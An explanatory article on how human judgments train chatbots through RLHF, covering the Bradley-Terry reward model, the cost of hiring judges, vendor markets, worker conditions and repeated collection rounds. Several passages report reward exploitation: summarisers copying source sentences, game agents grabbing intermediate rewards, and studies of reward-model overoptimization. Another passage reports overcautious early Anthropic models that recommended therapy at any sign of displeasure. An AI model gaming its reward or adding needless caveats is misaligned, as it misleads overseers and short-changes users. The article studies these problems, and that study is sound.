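# Human Feedback for Training Chatbots: Its Costs, Its Consistency and Ways to Need Less of It

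## How people's judgments train a chatbot

A chatbot begins as a language model, a program that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that predicting the next word of a web page is a different goal from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers close part of this gap with human-in-the-loop feedback, which means they collect people's judgments of the chatbot's replies during development and use them to train it. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare replies, a second model learns to predict their choices by giving each reply a numerical score, and the developers train the chatbot to write replies that score well.

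To collect such feedback, a developer has to find people, pay them, keep their standards consistent and decide whose opinions count. Knowing what a single judgment does makes it easier to see why each of these tasks is hard.

### One conversation through the loop

Suppose a user asks what to do about a landlord who has kept a deposit. The developers have the current chatbot write two replies. Reply A tells the user to ask for an itemised list of deductions and says the deadline for repayment depends on where they live. Reply B says the landlord has 14 days to pay, which is true only in some places. A human judge (a crowdworker, expert or ordinary user who compares or rates replies) reads both and picks A, and that choice is one comparison. If the two replies had been almost equally good, the comparison would have been a near-tie, and another judge might well have picked B.

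A chatbot writes far too many replies in training for people to judge them all. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used as few as 5,000 human choices for two million training episodes, each a prompt with a fresh reply. They could do this because a reward model scored the replies. A reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer, so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and reply instead of probabilities for the next word. Developers fit it to the human comparisons they have, and it can then score replies that nobody has read.

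Training then continues for a while without people. The chatbot writes a reply, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to make high-scoring replies more probable. (Ziegler and colleagues used proximal policy optimization, or PPO, as did Ouyang and colleagues.) Over many thousands of steps, the chatbot learns to write more replies like A. Its new replies also differ from the ones the judges saw, so the developers sample some of them, bring the judges back and retrain, in a cycle called a round.

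### The Bradley-Terry model

The scores mean nothing until some rule ties them to people's choices. The usual rule, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain, is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. Under it, the probability that a judge prefers A to B depends only on the difference between their scores, s(A) and s(B):

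P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference. Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of 3 points gives 0.95. Training looks for the scores that make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison the quantity to minimise, the loss, is

loss = −log P(chosen reply preferred to rejected reply)

and the developers average it over all their comparisons.

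Suppose that, early in training, the reward model gives reply A a score of 1.2 and reply B a score of 0.2. The difference of 1.0 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.73 that a judge picks A. The judge picked A, so the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge had picked B, the loss would have been −ln 0.27, or about 1.31. The correction is larger when the prediction is further from the judge's choice. Picking A pushes the two scores apart with a strength of 0.27, while picking B pushes them together with a strength of 0.73.

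If 100 judges see the same pair and 73 pick A, the average loss is lowest when the difference equals log(73/27), which is again about 1.0, so training moves the difference toward that value. With a single judge, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows, and only the other comparisons, which the same network has to fit, limit that growth. Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward model quickly overfitted if it was trained on the data more than once, fitting its training comparisons at the expense of new ones.

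The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 points to every score changes nothing. It also assumes that each reply has one score and that judges who choose differently are making random errors around it. If 27 people picked B because they wanted something else from an answer about landlords, the model cannot represent that.

A reward model is least trustworthy on text unlike the text it learned from, so developers hold the chatbot close to its starting point. Ziegler and colleagues did this by subtracting a penalty from each score:

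training reward = score − β × log(p_new / p_old)

Here p_new is the probability that the chatbot in training gives to the reply, p_old is the probability under the original model, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02 for InstructGPT, the family of models they trained at OpenAI. At that value, a reply that has become 100 times more likely loses about 0.09 points, and one that has become a million times more likely loses about 0.28. In the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, a weaker penalty led to higher scores but less natural text.

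### Why people compare replies

Chatbot training relies on human judgments because no program can reliably compute how good most replies are. Earlier systems for translation and summarisation trained on measures such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text, but a summary can share many words with its reference and still get the story wrong. Kaufmann and colleagues list similar failures from games, where some agents collected intermediate rewards without reaching the goal and others quit early to avoid losing points. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert argues that nobody can write human preferences down as a precise loss function, so training has to use people's choices instead. He makes an exception for tasks where a program can check the result, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct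 or whether every sentence of a poem begins with the letter g. Comparisons on these tasks need no judge.

A reward based on human judgments can go wrong in much the same way as one written by a programmer. After training on 60,000 human choices, the summarisation models of Ziegler and colleagues mostly copied whole sentences from the source. The researchers had told judges to penalise inaccuracy but had not mentioned copying, and they suspected that some judges treated copying as a quick sign of accuracy. The judges preferred these summaries to human-written ones, but not to a baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source.

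Besides comparing replies, people can give feedback through demonstrations, in which a person writes the reply the chatbot should give and the chatbot learns to imitate it. Every word of a demonstration carries information, and developers commonly start with a set of demonstrations before using comparisons. But the writer has to be able to do the task well. Most people can tell which of two explanations of tenancy law is clearer, but far fewer could write a good one. Kaufmann and colleagues also note that a system that learns by imitation struggles to outperform the person it imitates.

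A rating gives a single reply a score, say from 1 to 7. Ratings can show that two replies are both bad, which a comparison cannot. But the scale is hard to keep fixed, because one judge's 5 is another's 6 and standards shift as the replies improve. In a comparison, judges measure the replies against each other, so they need no fixed scale. Ziegler and colleagues tried absolute numbers early on and found that people could not make fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on artificial tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as absolute numbers.

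A choice between two replies yields at most one bit of information. Ziegler and colleagues therefore asked people to pick the best of four, which also spread the effort of reading the prompt over more replies. InstructGPT's contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time. A full ranking of nine contains 36 pairs, but these are not independent judgments. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass, so they had to process each prompt's pairs together. Ranking also takes more concentration than a simple choice. Some interfaces have people rate how much better the preferred reply is, although Lambert reports that developers have often reduced the rating to a plain choice before training the reward model.

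Written corrections take people even more work. In *Learning New Skills after Deployment* (2022), crowdworkers talked to a chatbot that could search the internet and marked each of its replies as satisfactory or not. They then chose from a list what needed improving and, depending on the choice, supplied a better search query, picked out the relevant part of the search results or wrote a better reply. Unlike a thumbs-down, such a correction shows developers what went wrong.

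### From Cobot to InstructGPT

Chat programs were learning from their human partners well before the term RLHF existed. In 2000 a software agent called Cobot ran in LambdaMOO, a text-based online community, where it proposed topics and introduced people to each other. Users could reward or punish it with typed commands. In *Cobot*, Isbell, Shelton and colleagues counted 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users over five months, about one for every twenty of Cobot's 63,123 actions. Satisfied users tended to stop giving feedback, other users grew bored with behaviour they had once liked, and a handful of "parents" trained Cobot far more than everyone else did. The researchers had Cobot learn a separate policy for each user, partly so that these few could not dominate it.

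At Facebook, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016), in *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop*, trained a question-answering bot on numerical rewards and written remarks from teachers. The teachers were simulated at first, and later were real workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Because updating the bot after each remark would have been hard to manage with real people, the researchers let it answer a large batch of questions, gathered the feedback and then retrained it, which is roughly how a round works today.

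Conversations for a chatbot to imitate are expensive to collect, so Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, trained a chatbot on feedback from the people it talked to. The chatbot estimated from the conversation whether its partner was satisfied, and when the estimate fell too low, it asked what it should have said instead. In a sample of 200 answers, 53 percent were lines that the chatbot could have used word for word. The rest were suggestions, instructions or lists of options, and the researchers trained on all the answers without cleaning them. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, extracted several reward signals from a fixed set of recorded conversations, used them for reinforcement learning, and tested the resulting models in live conversation.

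Ziegler and colleagues followed that work in penalising drift from the original model. They combined the penalty with a reward model and GPT-2, a pretrained language model with 774 million parameters. For simple matters of style, such as a positive tone, 5,000 choices were enough for judges to prefer the trained model's continuations to the original model's 86 to 88 percent of the time.

Ouyang and colleagues applied the method to open-ended requests to train InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and the data company Scale AI, after a screening test that measured, among other things, how well candidates spotted sensitive content and how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The training data contained demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and rankings for about 33,000. The researchers used another 31,000 prompts, without human labels, for reinforcement learning.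 With four to nine replies per prompt, the rankings contain between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs before ties are removed. The contractors also rated replies from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for faults such as invented facts.

This training had a large effect. Judges preferred the replies of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of its predecessor, GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the models were the same size, judges preferred InstructGPT 85 percent of the time. Contractors who had taken no screening test and produced no training data preferred it at about the same rate, so the result was not limited to the 40 contractors who trained it. But both groups came from the same vendors, so the second group's preferences are weak evidence of what the public would prefer. Later systems are harder to study this way. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released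 with its full human preference data and the methods behind it, and that the balance of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is unknown.

### Four limits

The bottleneck in human feedback consists of four limits, and more money relieves only some of them.

Training is limited partly by how many judgments a team can get in time. Comparisons help most while the chatbot still writes replies like those the judges saw, so a batch that arrives late is less useful, even if it was free. Lambert reports that developers have to book judges for mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

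The cost of human feedback includes recruiting, instructing and checking the judges as well as paying them. It can limit how many people judge each comparison. Ouyang and colleagues had a single contractor judge most comparisons because they could not justify paying for more.

Reliability means both how consistent a judgment is, between competent judges and for the same judge on different days, and how well it measures what the developers intended. Judges can agree and all be wrong, as the copied summaries suggest.

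The judgments represent only some people's views. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that InstructGPT reflected the preferences of contractors who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, the instructions OpenAI's researchers gave them, and prompts that came largely from OpenAI's customers. Another 10,000 comparisons from the same 40 people would measure those people's preferences more precisely without showing what other people prefer.

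A remedy for one limit can worsen another. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so that they could talk closely with people who did the work full-time, but conceded that the group was clearly not representative of the people the models would affect. Their screening test had a soft cutoff of 75 percent agreement with the researchers' labels, which favoured consistent judges but probably also turned away careful people who saw things differently. AI models can judge replies quickly and cheaply, but then someone has to find out whose preferences they reproduce. Asking several people the same question reduces the number of questions a team can ask. A team that can collect 30,000 judgments and wants three opinions on every pair can cover only 10,000 pairs, so its reward model learns from a third as many conversations.

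## Budgeting the judgments

Most companies that recruit judges advertise hourly pay, while a reward model learns from comparisons. A budget therefore has to turn hours into comparisons that are good enough to keep. For one item, meaning one pair of replies, the sum is

cost per usable item = (minutes per judgment / 60) × hourly pay × judges per item / share of items kept

The team divides by the share of pairs it keeps because it also pays for the pairs it throws out, such as those whose judges rushed or misread the instructions.

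Suppose a team improving a general-purpose chatbot pays judges $50 an hour, each judgment takes 5 minutes, three judges see each pair, and the team keeps 80 percent of the pairs. One judgment then costs $4.17 and three cost $12.50, so a usable pair costs $12.50 / 0.8, or about $15.63. For 10,000 usable pairs, the team pays $156,250. If it repeats the collection for six rounds because the chatbot's replies change as it trains, it pays $937,500.

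Under the same assumptions, the team needs 12,500 pairs and 37,500 judgments to end up with 10,000 usable pairs. The judgments take 3,125 hours, so forty judges working 20 hours a week would need almost four weeks for each round.

The inputs multiply, so the ones that vary most between projects have the largest effect on the bill.

| Change to the example | Per usable pair | One round of 10,000 | Six rounds |
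|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $15.63 | $156,250 | $937,500 |
| One judge instead of three | $5.21 | $52,083 | $312,500 |
| 50 percent kept instead of 80 | $25.00 | $250,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 10 minutes instead of 5 | $31.25 | $312,500 | $1,875,000 |
| $105 an hour instead of $50 | $32.81 | $328,125 | $1,968,750 |
| $350 an hour instead of $50 | $109.38 | $1,093,750 | $6,562,500 |

Using one judge instead of three saves two thirds of the money. Whether the second and third opinions are worth paying for depends on how often judges disagree.

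### Minutes per judgment

Two 300-word replies take about two and a half minutes to read, so a judge given 5 minutes has about the same time left to think. Checking facts takes longer. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI model trained to search the web and write answers with references. Judges needed about 10 minutes to compare two answers. The full procedure included rating how trustworthy the sources were and marking how well each claim was supported, although for most of the project the researchers required every step only a tenth of the time. The judges also didn't have to do their own research, only decide whether the references or common knowledge supported a claim. A judge who had to look up the law on tenants' deposits unaided could easily take longer than 10 minutes.

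At that pace, the project's 21,548 comparisons would take about 3,600 hours. The researchers trained their final reward models on about 16,000 of the comparisons and used the other 5,500 only for evaluation. A team that wants 10,000 pairs for training and splits its data in the same way has to buy about 13,400 usable pairs, which raises the cost of a round in the example from $156,250 to about $210,000.

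Some of the hours are spent finding and preparing judges. Nakano and colleagues gave candidates a paid trial lasting a few hours and checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons and had every judge do the same ones. If the team in the example tries out 60 people for four hours each, it spends $12,000. If it keeps 40 of them and each does 100 practice comparisons, that costs another $16,667. Two staff members to write instructions, answer questions and check the work might cost $150,000 over the life of the project. These assumed overheads add about $3 to the cost of each of the 60,000 usable pairs and bring the total for six rounds to about $1.12 million.

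The number of people hired can be a poor guide to how much work gets done. In the WebGPT project, the five most active of the 56 contractors provided about half of the data. If a couple of such people leave, a round of data collection can fall weeks behind schedule.

### Hourly pay

Pay varies far more than the time a judgment takes. *Workers are getting paid to teach AI how to do their jobs*, from CBS News, cites Mercor, which recruits people to train AI models, as saying that these jobs pay an average of $105 an hour. Mercor offered $50 an hour to generalists, who review AI search results and look for errors, and up to $350 to people with expertise in psychiatry. The psychiatry rate also covered designing clinical scenarios, in addition to evaluating replies. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports an even higher rate, which recruiters were advertising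 to civil rights attorneys.

Advertised pay also varies by platform. The job board AITraining.jobs tracks the rates that such companies advertise, and on 4 December 2026 it found 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate. For roles open to people in the United States, its *AI Training Rate Card* puts the median rate for law, medicine and finance at $300 an hour on Surge AI and $24 on Volga Partners. In the typical kind of work, the best-paying platform offered 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. These advertised rates do not show how many hours anyone worked at them. A category such as "law, medicine and finance" also covers jobs that need very different qualifications, so part of the gap may come from the mix of jobs.

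Few teams need experts for everything. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 usable pairs in a round concern mental health and go to judges who earn $350 an hour and take 10 minutes per judgment. Those pairs cost $218.75 each, or $218,750 in total, while the other 9,000 cost $140,625 at the generalist rate. A tenth of the pairs takes up 61 percent of the budget, so deciding which questions need a psychiatrist can save more than any discount on the rest.

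A team that goes through a vendor also pays the vendor's margin. Mercor says it pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026). That is about $1.5 billion a year if the payments run every day. Bianet, a Turkish news site, put the company's gross revenue at an annualised $2 billion by June 2026, so contractors would receive about 73 cents of each dollar clients spend. This is a rough estimate, because the two figures come from different months and Mercor was growing fast. At that share, the price of a usable pair in the example rises from $15.63 to about $21.40, before the team's own overheads.

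Divided equally among the contractors, $4 million a day is about $133 each, which pays for nine hours of work a week at $105 an hour. If the example's 40 judges worked only those hours, a round would take them nearly nine weeks instead of four.

### Buying from a vendor

A team with enough money may still have to wait. Vendors have a limited number of suitable judges, and Lambert compares getting access to them with getting sought-after computer chips. Vendors favour large budgets and famous names, so a small or unknown team may struggle to get data quickly. Postponing is also hard, because vendors plan their workforces weeks or months ahead and may have promised the same judges to someone else by then. Vendors often discount a new customer's first batches to win further business.

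After signing the contract, the two sides agree on instructions, a long document that sets priorities and covers awkward cases. Lambert's example of a smaller contract costs about $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a new batch each week. The team spends the first weeks mostly on calibration, reading the early comparisons and revising instructions that judges have understood differently, so it discards a larger share of the early batches than of later ones.

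The 80 percent in the running example must therefore be an average. Suppose the batches are equal in size and the team keeps 50 percent of the pairs in the first, 70 percent in the second and 90 percent in the remaining four, or 80 percent overall. A usable pair then costs $25.00 in the first week and $13.89 from the third week on. If the team bought only the first two batches, a usable pair would cost $20.83 on average. A short trial contract is a safe way to test a vendor, but it is a poor guide to what the data will cost later. At between $15.63 and $21.40 per usable pair, $500,000 buys roughly 23,000 to 32,000 pairs.

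By the fourth or fifth week, the data should be visibly improving the model. To check this, the team needs its training code and tests ready before the first batch arrives. Lambert warns that teams new to this work may see no improvement and still have to keep collecting comparisons of replies from a model they have lost confidence in. He thinks developers probably "waste" millions of dollars on preference data that never goes into a final model, and he treats this as a normal cost of the business. If the team in the example abandons one round in six, each pair it trains on costs 20 percent more, $18.75 instead of $15.63.

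Contracts carry other risks. According to Lambert, some data companies delivered what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action. Default terms often forbid customers to release what they make from the data, which matters to a team that plans to publish its dataset or model. A vendor's ownership can also change. According to *Feeding the machine*, a report in The Verge, when Meta took a 49 percent stake in Scale AI in June 2025, rival laboratories left because they doubted that Scale would remain neutral, and demand at another vendor, Handshake, tripled overnight. An industry executive told Fast Company Middle East that AI companies commonly order training data from several vendors and compare the results. This protects the buyer, but each vendor's judges need their own calibration period, so a team that splits one contract between two vendors discards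 more early data.

### Time limits and unpaid work

Allowing less time for each judgment looks like the cheapest way to cut the bill. Bianet interviewed a communications expert, identified as Victoria, who worked through a vendor on a project for a leading AI laboratory. Soon after she started, the client sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and workers received no pay for tasks that ran over. The project's workforce also tripled. Victoria spent unpaid hours refreshing her screen for new tasks, and her billed time fell from 20 hours a week to a total of three hours over her last two weeks. At the $50 an hour that Mercor offers generalists, those three hours would have earned her $150. She left after a little over two months.

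Time limits like these can make a budget misleading. If the limit is 5 minutes but a careful judgment takes 8, a judge paid $4.17 for it earns $31 an hour instead of $50. If running over forfeits the whole payment, the judge earns nothing for those 8 minutes. Either way, the judge has a reason to hurry, and hurried choices can look normal in the data because each comparison records only an A or a B. Nakano and colleagues avoided this incentive by paying for hours worked. In their surveys, the vast majority of contractors said they enjoyed the work and the pay was fair, while a significant minority found it repetitive. However, the surveys included only people who had completed at least 32 tasks, so they left out those who quit early.

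Checking the hours also costs money. Mercor requires its workers to install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI, a spokeswoman told Mint in *Job seekers find a new source of income*. If a team pays $50 an hour for human opinions and gets a chatbot's instead, it has wasted all of that money and may not notice.

Work can also stop without warning or start at short notice. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them", 2026) describes Katya, a former content marketer who began writing model answers and grading criteria through Mercor. The project paused two days later, and a few days after that a manager announced that it was over. Her next offer, to rate conversations between users and a chatbot, came on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory call. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep.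 Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, told Bianet that his team of 30 learned by email that their two-year project had ended.

Individual accounts do not show how common such treatment is, but some of the complaints have reached the courts. Bianet reports that Scale AI agreed in April 2026 to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included unpaid waiting time, intrusive monitoring and the misclassification of workers as contractors. Surge AI faces class-action claims of wage theft. Even a high hourly rate does not provide a steady income when work is irregular. Vermes, in *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*, cites research by a trade union, the Communications Workers of America, in which 22 percent of the workers said they had experienced homelessness.

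The team also loses money when judges leave. In the running example, the trial and practice comparisons for each new judge cost about $617, the same as 148 judgments. A team that runs six rounds with gaps between them may have to pay this repeatedly unless it gives its judges enough steady work to keep them.

### Labelling and computing costs

People have disagreed about whether data labelling or computing costs more in training a large model. Zhu and Kang, in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, estimated that labelling cost 3.1 times as much as the marginal compute for training in 2024. For labelling, they added up the estimated revenues of major vendors, including Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Labelbox. For compute, they added up the reported training costs of top models released that year, including GPT-4o, Llama 3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3.

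The two totals cover different things. Zhu and Kang counted only final training runs and, as their footnotes say, left out earlier research and the building of data centres. The vendors' revenue covers a whole year of sales, including data that customers used in experiments or threw away. Some of that revenue came from unrelated work, such as Scale's labelling for self-driving cars. It also excludes what the AI companies paid judges they hired directly.

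Counting more of the compute reverses the result. According to *Feeding the machine*, Scale reportedly took in $870 million in 2024 and Surge more than $1 billion. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated from reports based on investor documents that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development that year. The two vendors' combined revenue is less than two fifths of that sum. Even the upper end of the range that Oxford Economics (2025) gave for the American data annotation market in 2024, $2.7 billion to $5.0 billion, only equals OpenAI's bill. (The report appears on the website of Scale, which has an interest in a large market.)

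Sorting models by release date also leaves out some expensive runs. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably trained GPT-4.5 between May and September 2024, on 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At $2 per chip-hour, the middle of Epoch AI's ranges for chip count and run length gives a cost of about $430 million. OpenAI released the model in 2025, so a count of models released in 2024 excludes it.

Figures for 2025 suggest the same. *Feeding the machine* cites rough estimates from investors and industry insiders that AI laboratories spent over $10 billion on human data that year, but warns that no good statistics exist. About five companies accounted for the vast majority of this spending. OpenAI expected to spend more than $9 billion on training in 2025 and perhaps $19 billion in 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*. If OpenAI accounted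 for a fifth of the spending on human data, its expected training bill for 2025 was more than four times its human data bill.

Much of the money now goes to work other than comparisons, such as having professionals write rubrics, detailed lists of what a good answer to a particular request should contain. A single rubric often takes 10 hours or more, which at $105 an hour costs at least $1,050. People in the data industry told The Verge that laboratories order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a training run, so rubrics for one run could cost from about $10 million to more than $100 million. Sales were still climbing in 2026. Hornstein and Weinberg reported in *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* that Handshake's gross annualised revenue from AI training had risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion.

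Zhu and Kang have a better case when a team only fine-tunes an existing model. They estimated that SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, needed $360 of compute and 600 high-quality examples. MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model, needed about $500,000 of compute and 140,000 examples. They assumed that human labelling would cost $100 per example, which is 167 times the cost of compute for SkyRL-SQL and 28 times for MiniMax-M1. That price isn't based on either project, and MiniMax's examples may not have come from human labellers. But even at the running example's price of $15.63, labelling would cost 26 times as much as compute for SkyRL-SQL and more than four times as much for MiniMax-M1. For MiniMax-M1, the two costs would be equal at $3.57 per example, which is less than the price of a single 5-minute judgment at $50 an hour.

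A team can compare its own judging and computing costs in the same way. At $2 per chip-hour, the $156,250 it pays judges for one round would rent 100 H100 chips for about a month. If its training uses less computing than that, the judges are the larger expense, and the team will save more by asking fewer or better questions, or by giving some of them to much cheaper model judges, than by making its training code more efficient.

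## Repeating the collection as the chatbot improves

The budget in the running example pays for six rounds of 10,000 comparisons. The team could buy all 60,000 at the start for about the same price and avoid restarting the work five times. But most of those comparisons would then be between replies that the chatbot no longer writes once training takes effect.

A reward model might learn from many choices like the one about the landlord that a caveat about where the user lives marks a good reply. That could be a fair guide to the starting chatbot's replies. But a chatbot that trains on the scores may start adding the caveat to every reply, even when the user has said where they live. The original comparisons contain few replies with needless caveats, so the reward model keeps scoring such replies highly.

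Anthropic had a similar problem. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes early models that recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. The researchers concluded that they had trained too hard for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The replies' harmlessness scores were already near the top of the range found in the comparisons, and the reward model had few examples to learn from at that level.

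On-policy data consists of judgments of replies from the current chatbot or a close predecessor. "Policy" is the reinforcement-learning term for the model in training. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes offline RLHF, which uses only comparisons collected beforehand, from online RLHF, which collects more during training. Anthropic's online RLHF produced new models about once a week.

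### How training exploits a reward model

Measuring this exploitation with human judges would take an enormous number of judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the judges with a "gold" model, a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, and treated its preferences as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of replies and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised a language model's replies for a small reward model's score and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

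To describe the curve, they measured how far the language model had moved from its starting point. The measure is the KL divergence, the average over the new model's replies of the log(p_new / p_old) term from the RLHF penalty. With d as its square root, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

They also tested best-of-n sampling, in which the model writes n replies and the reward model picks one. There the formula was

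gold score = d × (α − β × d)

In both formulas, α determines the early gains and β determines how strongly exploitation reduces them. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α / 2β. If, for illustration, α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 at a distance of 2.5 and falls back to zero at 5. Halving β doubles both the peak score and the distance at which it occurs.

More data raised the gold score and reduced exploitation, although Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Collecting four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A penalty on distance had the same effect as stopping earlier. It limited the damage but did not improve the gold score at any given distance, though the researchers warned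 that this result might depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, gave a formula for how the best achievable gain depends on the amount of data. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained smaller ones on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The gain grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Doubling the comparisons from 10,000 to 20,000 raises that square root from 3.03 to 3.15, or by less than 4 percent. The pattern held even when random noise reversed a third of the labels. Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a team can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

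All the replies in that experiment came from the starting model, so the result describes what happens when a team makes one large purchase. For repeated rounds, Gao and colleagues could only make a prediction. If a team covers the same distance d in k equal stages and trains a new reward model at each, the final gold score rises by

β × d × log k

The logarithm of 3 is 1.10 and that of 6 is 1.79, so three rounds would give 61 percent of the gain from six at half the price. The prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances can be added together, which the researchers did not test. More rounds do not reduce the errors caused by random noise in the scores, which leads training to favour replies that scored well by luck.

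Exploitation also occurs in methods that train the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization (DPO). *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when quality is measured by GPT-4's preferences.

### Anthropic's weekly updates

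Anthropic tested repeated collection with human crowdworkers, who chatted with models of 52 billion parameters and chose the more helpful of two replies at each turn. They made 44,000 helpfulness comparisons with an initial model. They made another 52,000 with rejection sampling, in which the model usually wrote 16 candidates for each reply and an early reward model picked the best. Then, over about five weeks, they made 22,000 online comparisons of replies from chatbots trained with RLHF.

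About once a week, Bai and colleagues added the new comparisons to the old ones, trained new reward models and chatbots, and had the crowdworkers use the new chatbots. They kept several versions in use at once because reinforcement learning tends to make replies less varied. This also let them compare the versions.

Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to earlier ones, but the online models had about 20 percent more data and better training settings. To control for these differences, the researchers did two training runs with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One run used only comparisons from the initial model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the chatbot trained on the mixture, so the same number of judgments improved the chatbot more when some of them were about better replies.

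The test does not isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from rejection sampling. The crowdworkers also changed during the project, and Bai and colleagues thought their quality had probably improved. That may have made the later comparisons better regardless of which chatbot wrote the replies.

The final reward model correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choices 74 percent of the time on comparisons from the initial model, 70 percent on those from rejection sampling and 67 percent on the online ones. It was trained on data from all three sources, so the decline probably wasn't caused by unfamiliar replies. The researchers concluded that good replies are harder to tell apart. They had excluded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest preference, and including these near-ties might have made the decline steeper.

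### Llama 2's fourteen batches

Meta collected far more comparisons, 1,418,091 in 14 weekly batches, according to *LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). More than half arrived in the last four weeks, because Meta kept adding judges, who became faster with practice.

| Batch | Comparisons | Turns per conversation | Tokens per example | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 4.4 | 547 | 159 |
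| 5 | 49,375 | 3.7 | 604 | 163 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 3.7 | 724 | 230 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 4.3 | 1,008 | 259 |

Each example is a conversation with one of the replies. Over the 14 weeks, examples became 84 percent longer, measured in tokens (words or parts of words). Meta deliberately collected more conversations with several turns, but the average number of turns dipped and then returned to about where it began, so the extra length came mainly from longer turns. A budget that allows 5 minutes per judgment in the first round may therefore be too small by the last.

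Meta's judges wrote a prompt, chose between replies from two versions of the model and marked how much better their choice was. Over the weeks, the share of near-ties rose sharply and the share of strong preferences fell. Touvron and colleagues explain that judges increasingly had to choose between two equally good replies. Near-ties became more common even though Meta had asked the judges to move from simple to more complex prompts.

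Meta's reward models were also least accurate on near-ties. Meta trained one model for helpfulness and one for safety, and tested each on comparisons held out of training.

| Judge's rating of the preferred reply | Helpfulness model, helpfulness test | Safety model, safety test |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
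| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

The helpfulness model did little better than chance on near-ties, where judges may disagree with each other. Its accuracy was still rising with more data when the collection ended. This does not contradict Aouad and colleagues, because their curve never levels off, although each further gain takes many more comparisons. Their curve also shows the quality of the replies rather than the accuracy of the reward model.

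Meta trained five successive RLHF versions of the chatbot and collected comparisons of its latest models' replies before each one. Up to the third version, it trained each chatbot only on the best replies from the version before, and the third became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best replies from all earlier versions fixed the problem. Meta also kept public comparisons of other models' replies in its reward models' training data and saw no harm from them.

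### The arithmetic of near-ties

Small differences take many judgments to detect. If people have no preference between A and B, the share who pick A in a sample of n independent judgments varies around 50 percent with a standard error of √(0.25 / n). About 95 percent of such samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of 50 percent. For a win rate to stand out, its distance from 50 percent, the margin m, must be at least that large:

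n = 1.96² × 0.25 / m² ≈ 0.96 / m²

The last column below gives the cost at the running example's $4.17 per judgment.

| Win rate | Margin | Judgments needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 20 points | 24 | $100 |
| 55% | 5 points | 384 | $1,600 |
| 52% | 2 points | 2,401 | $10,000 |

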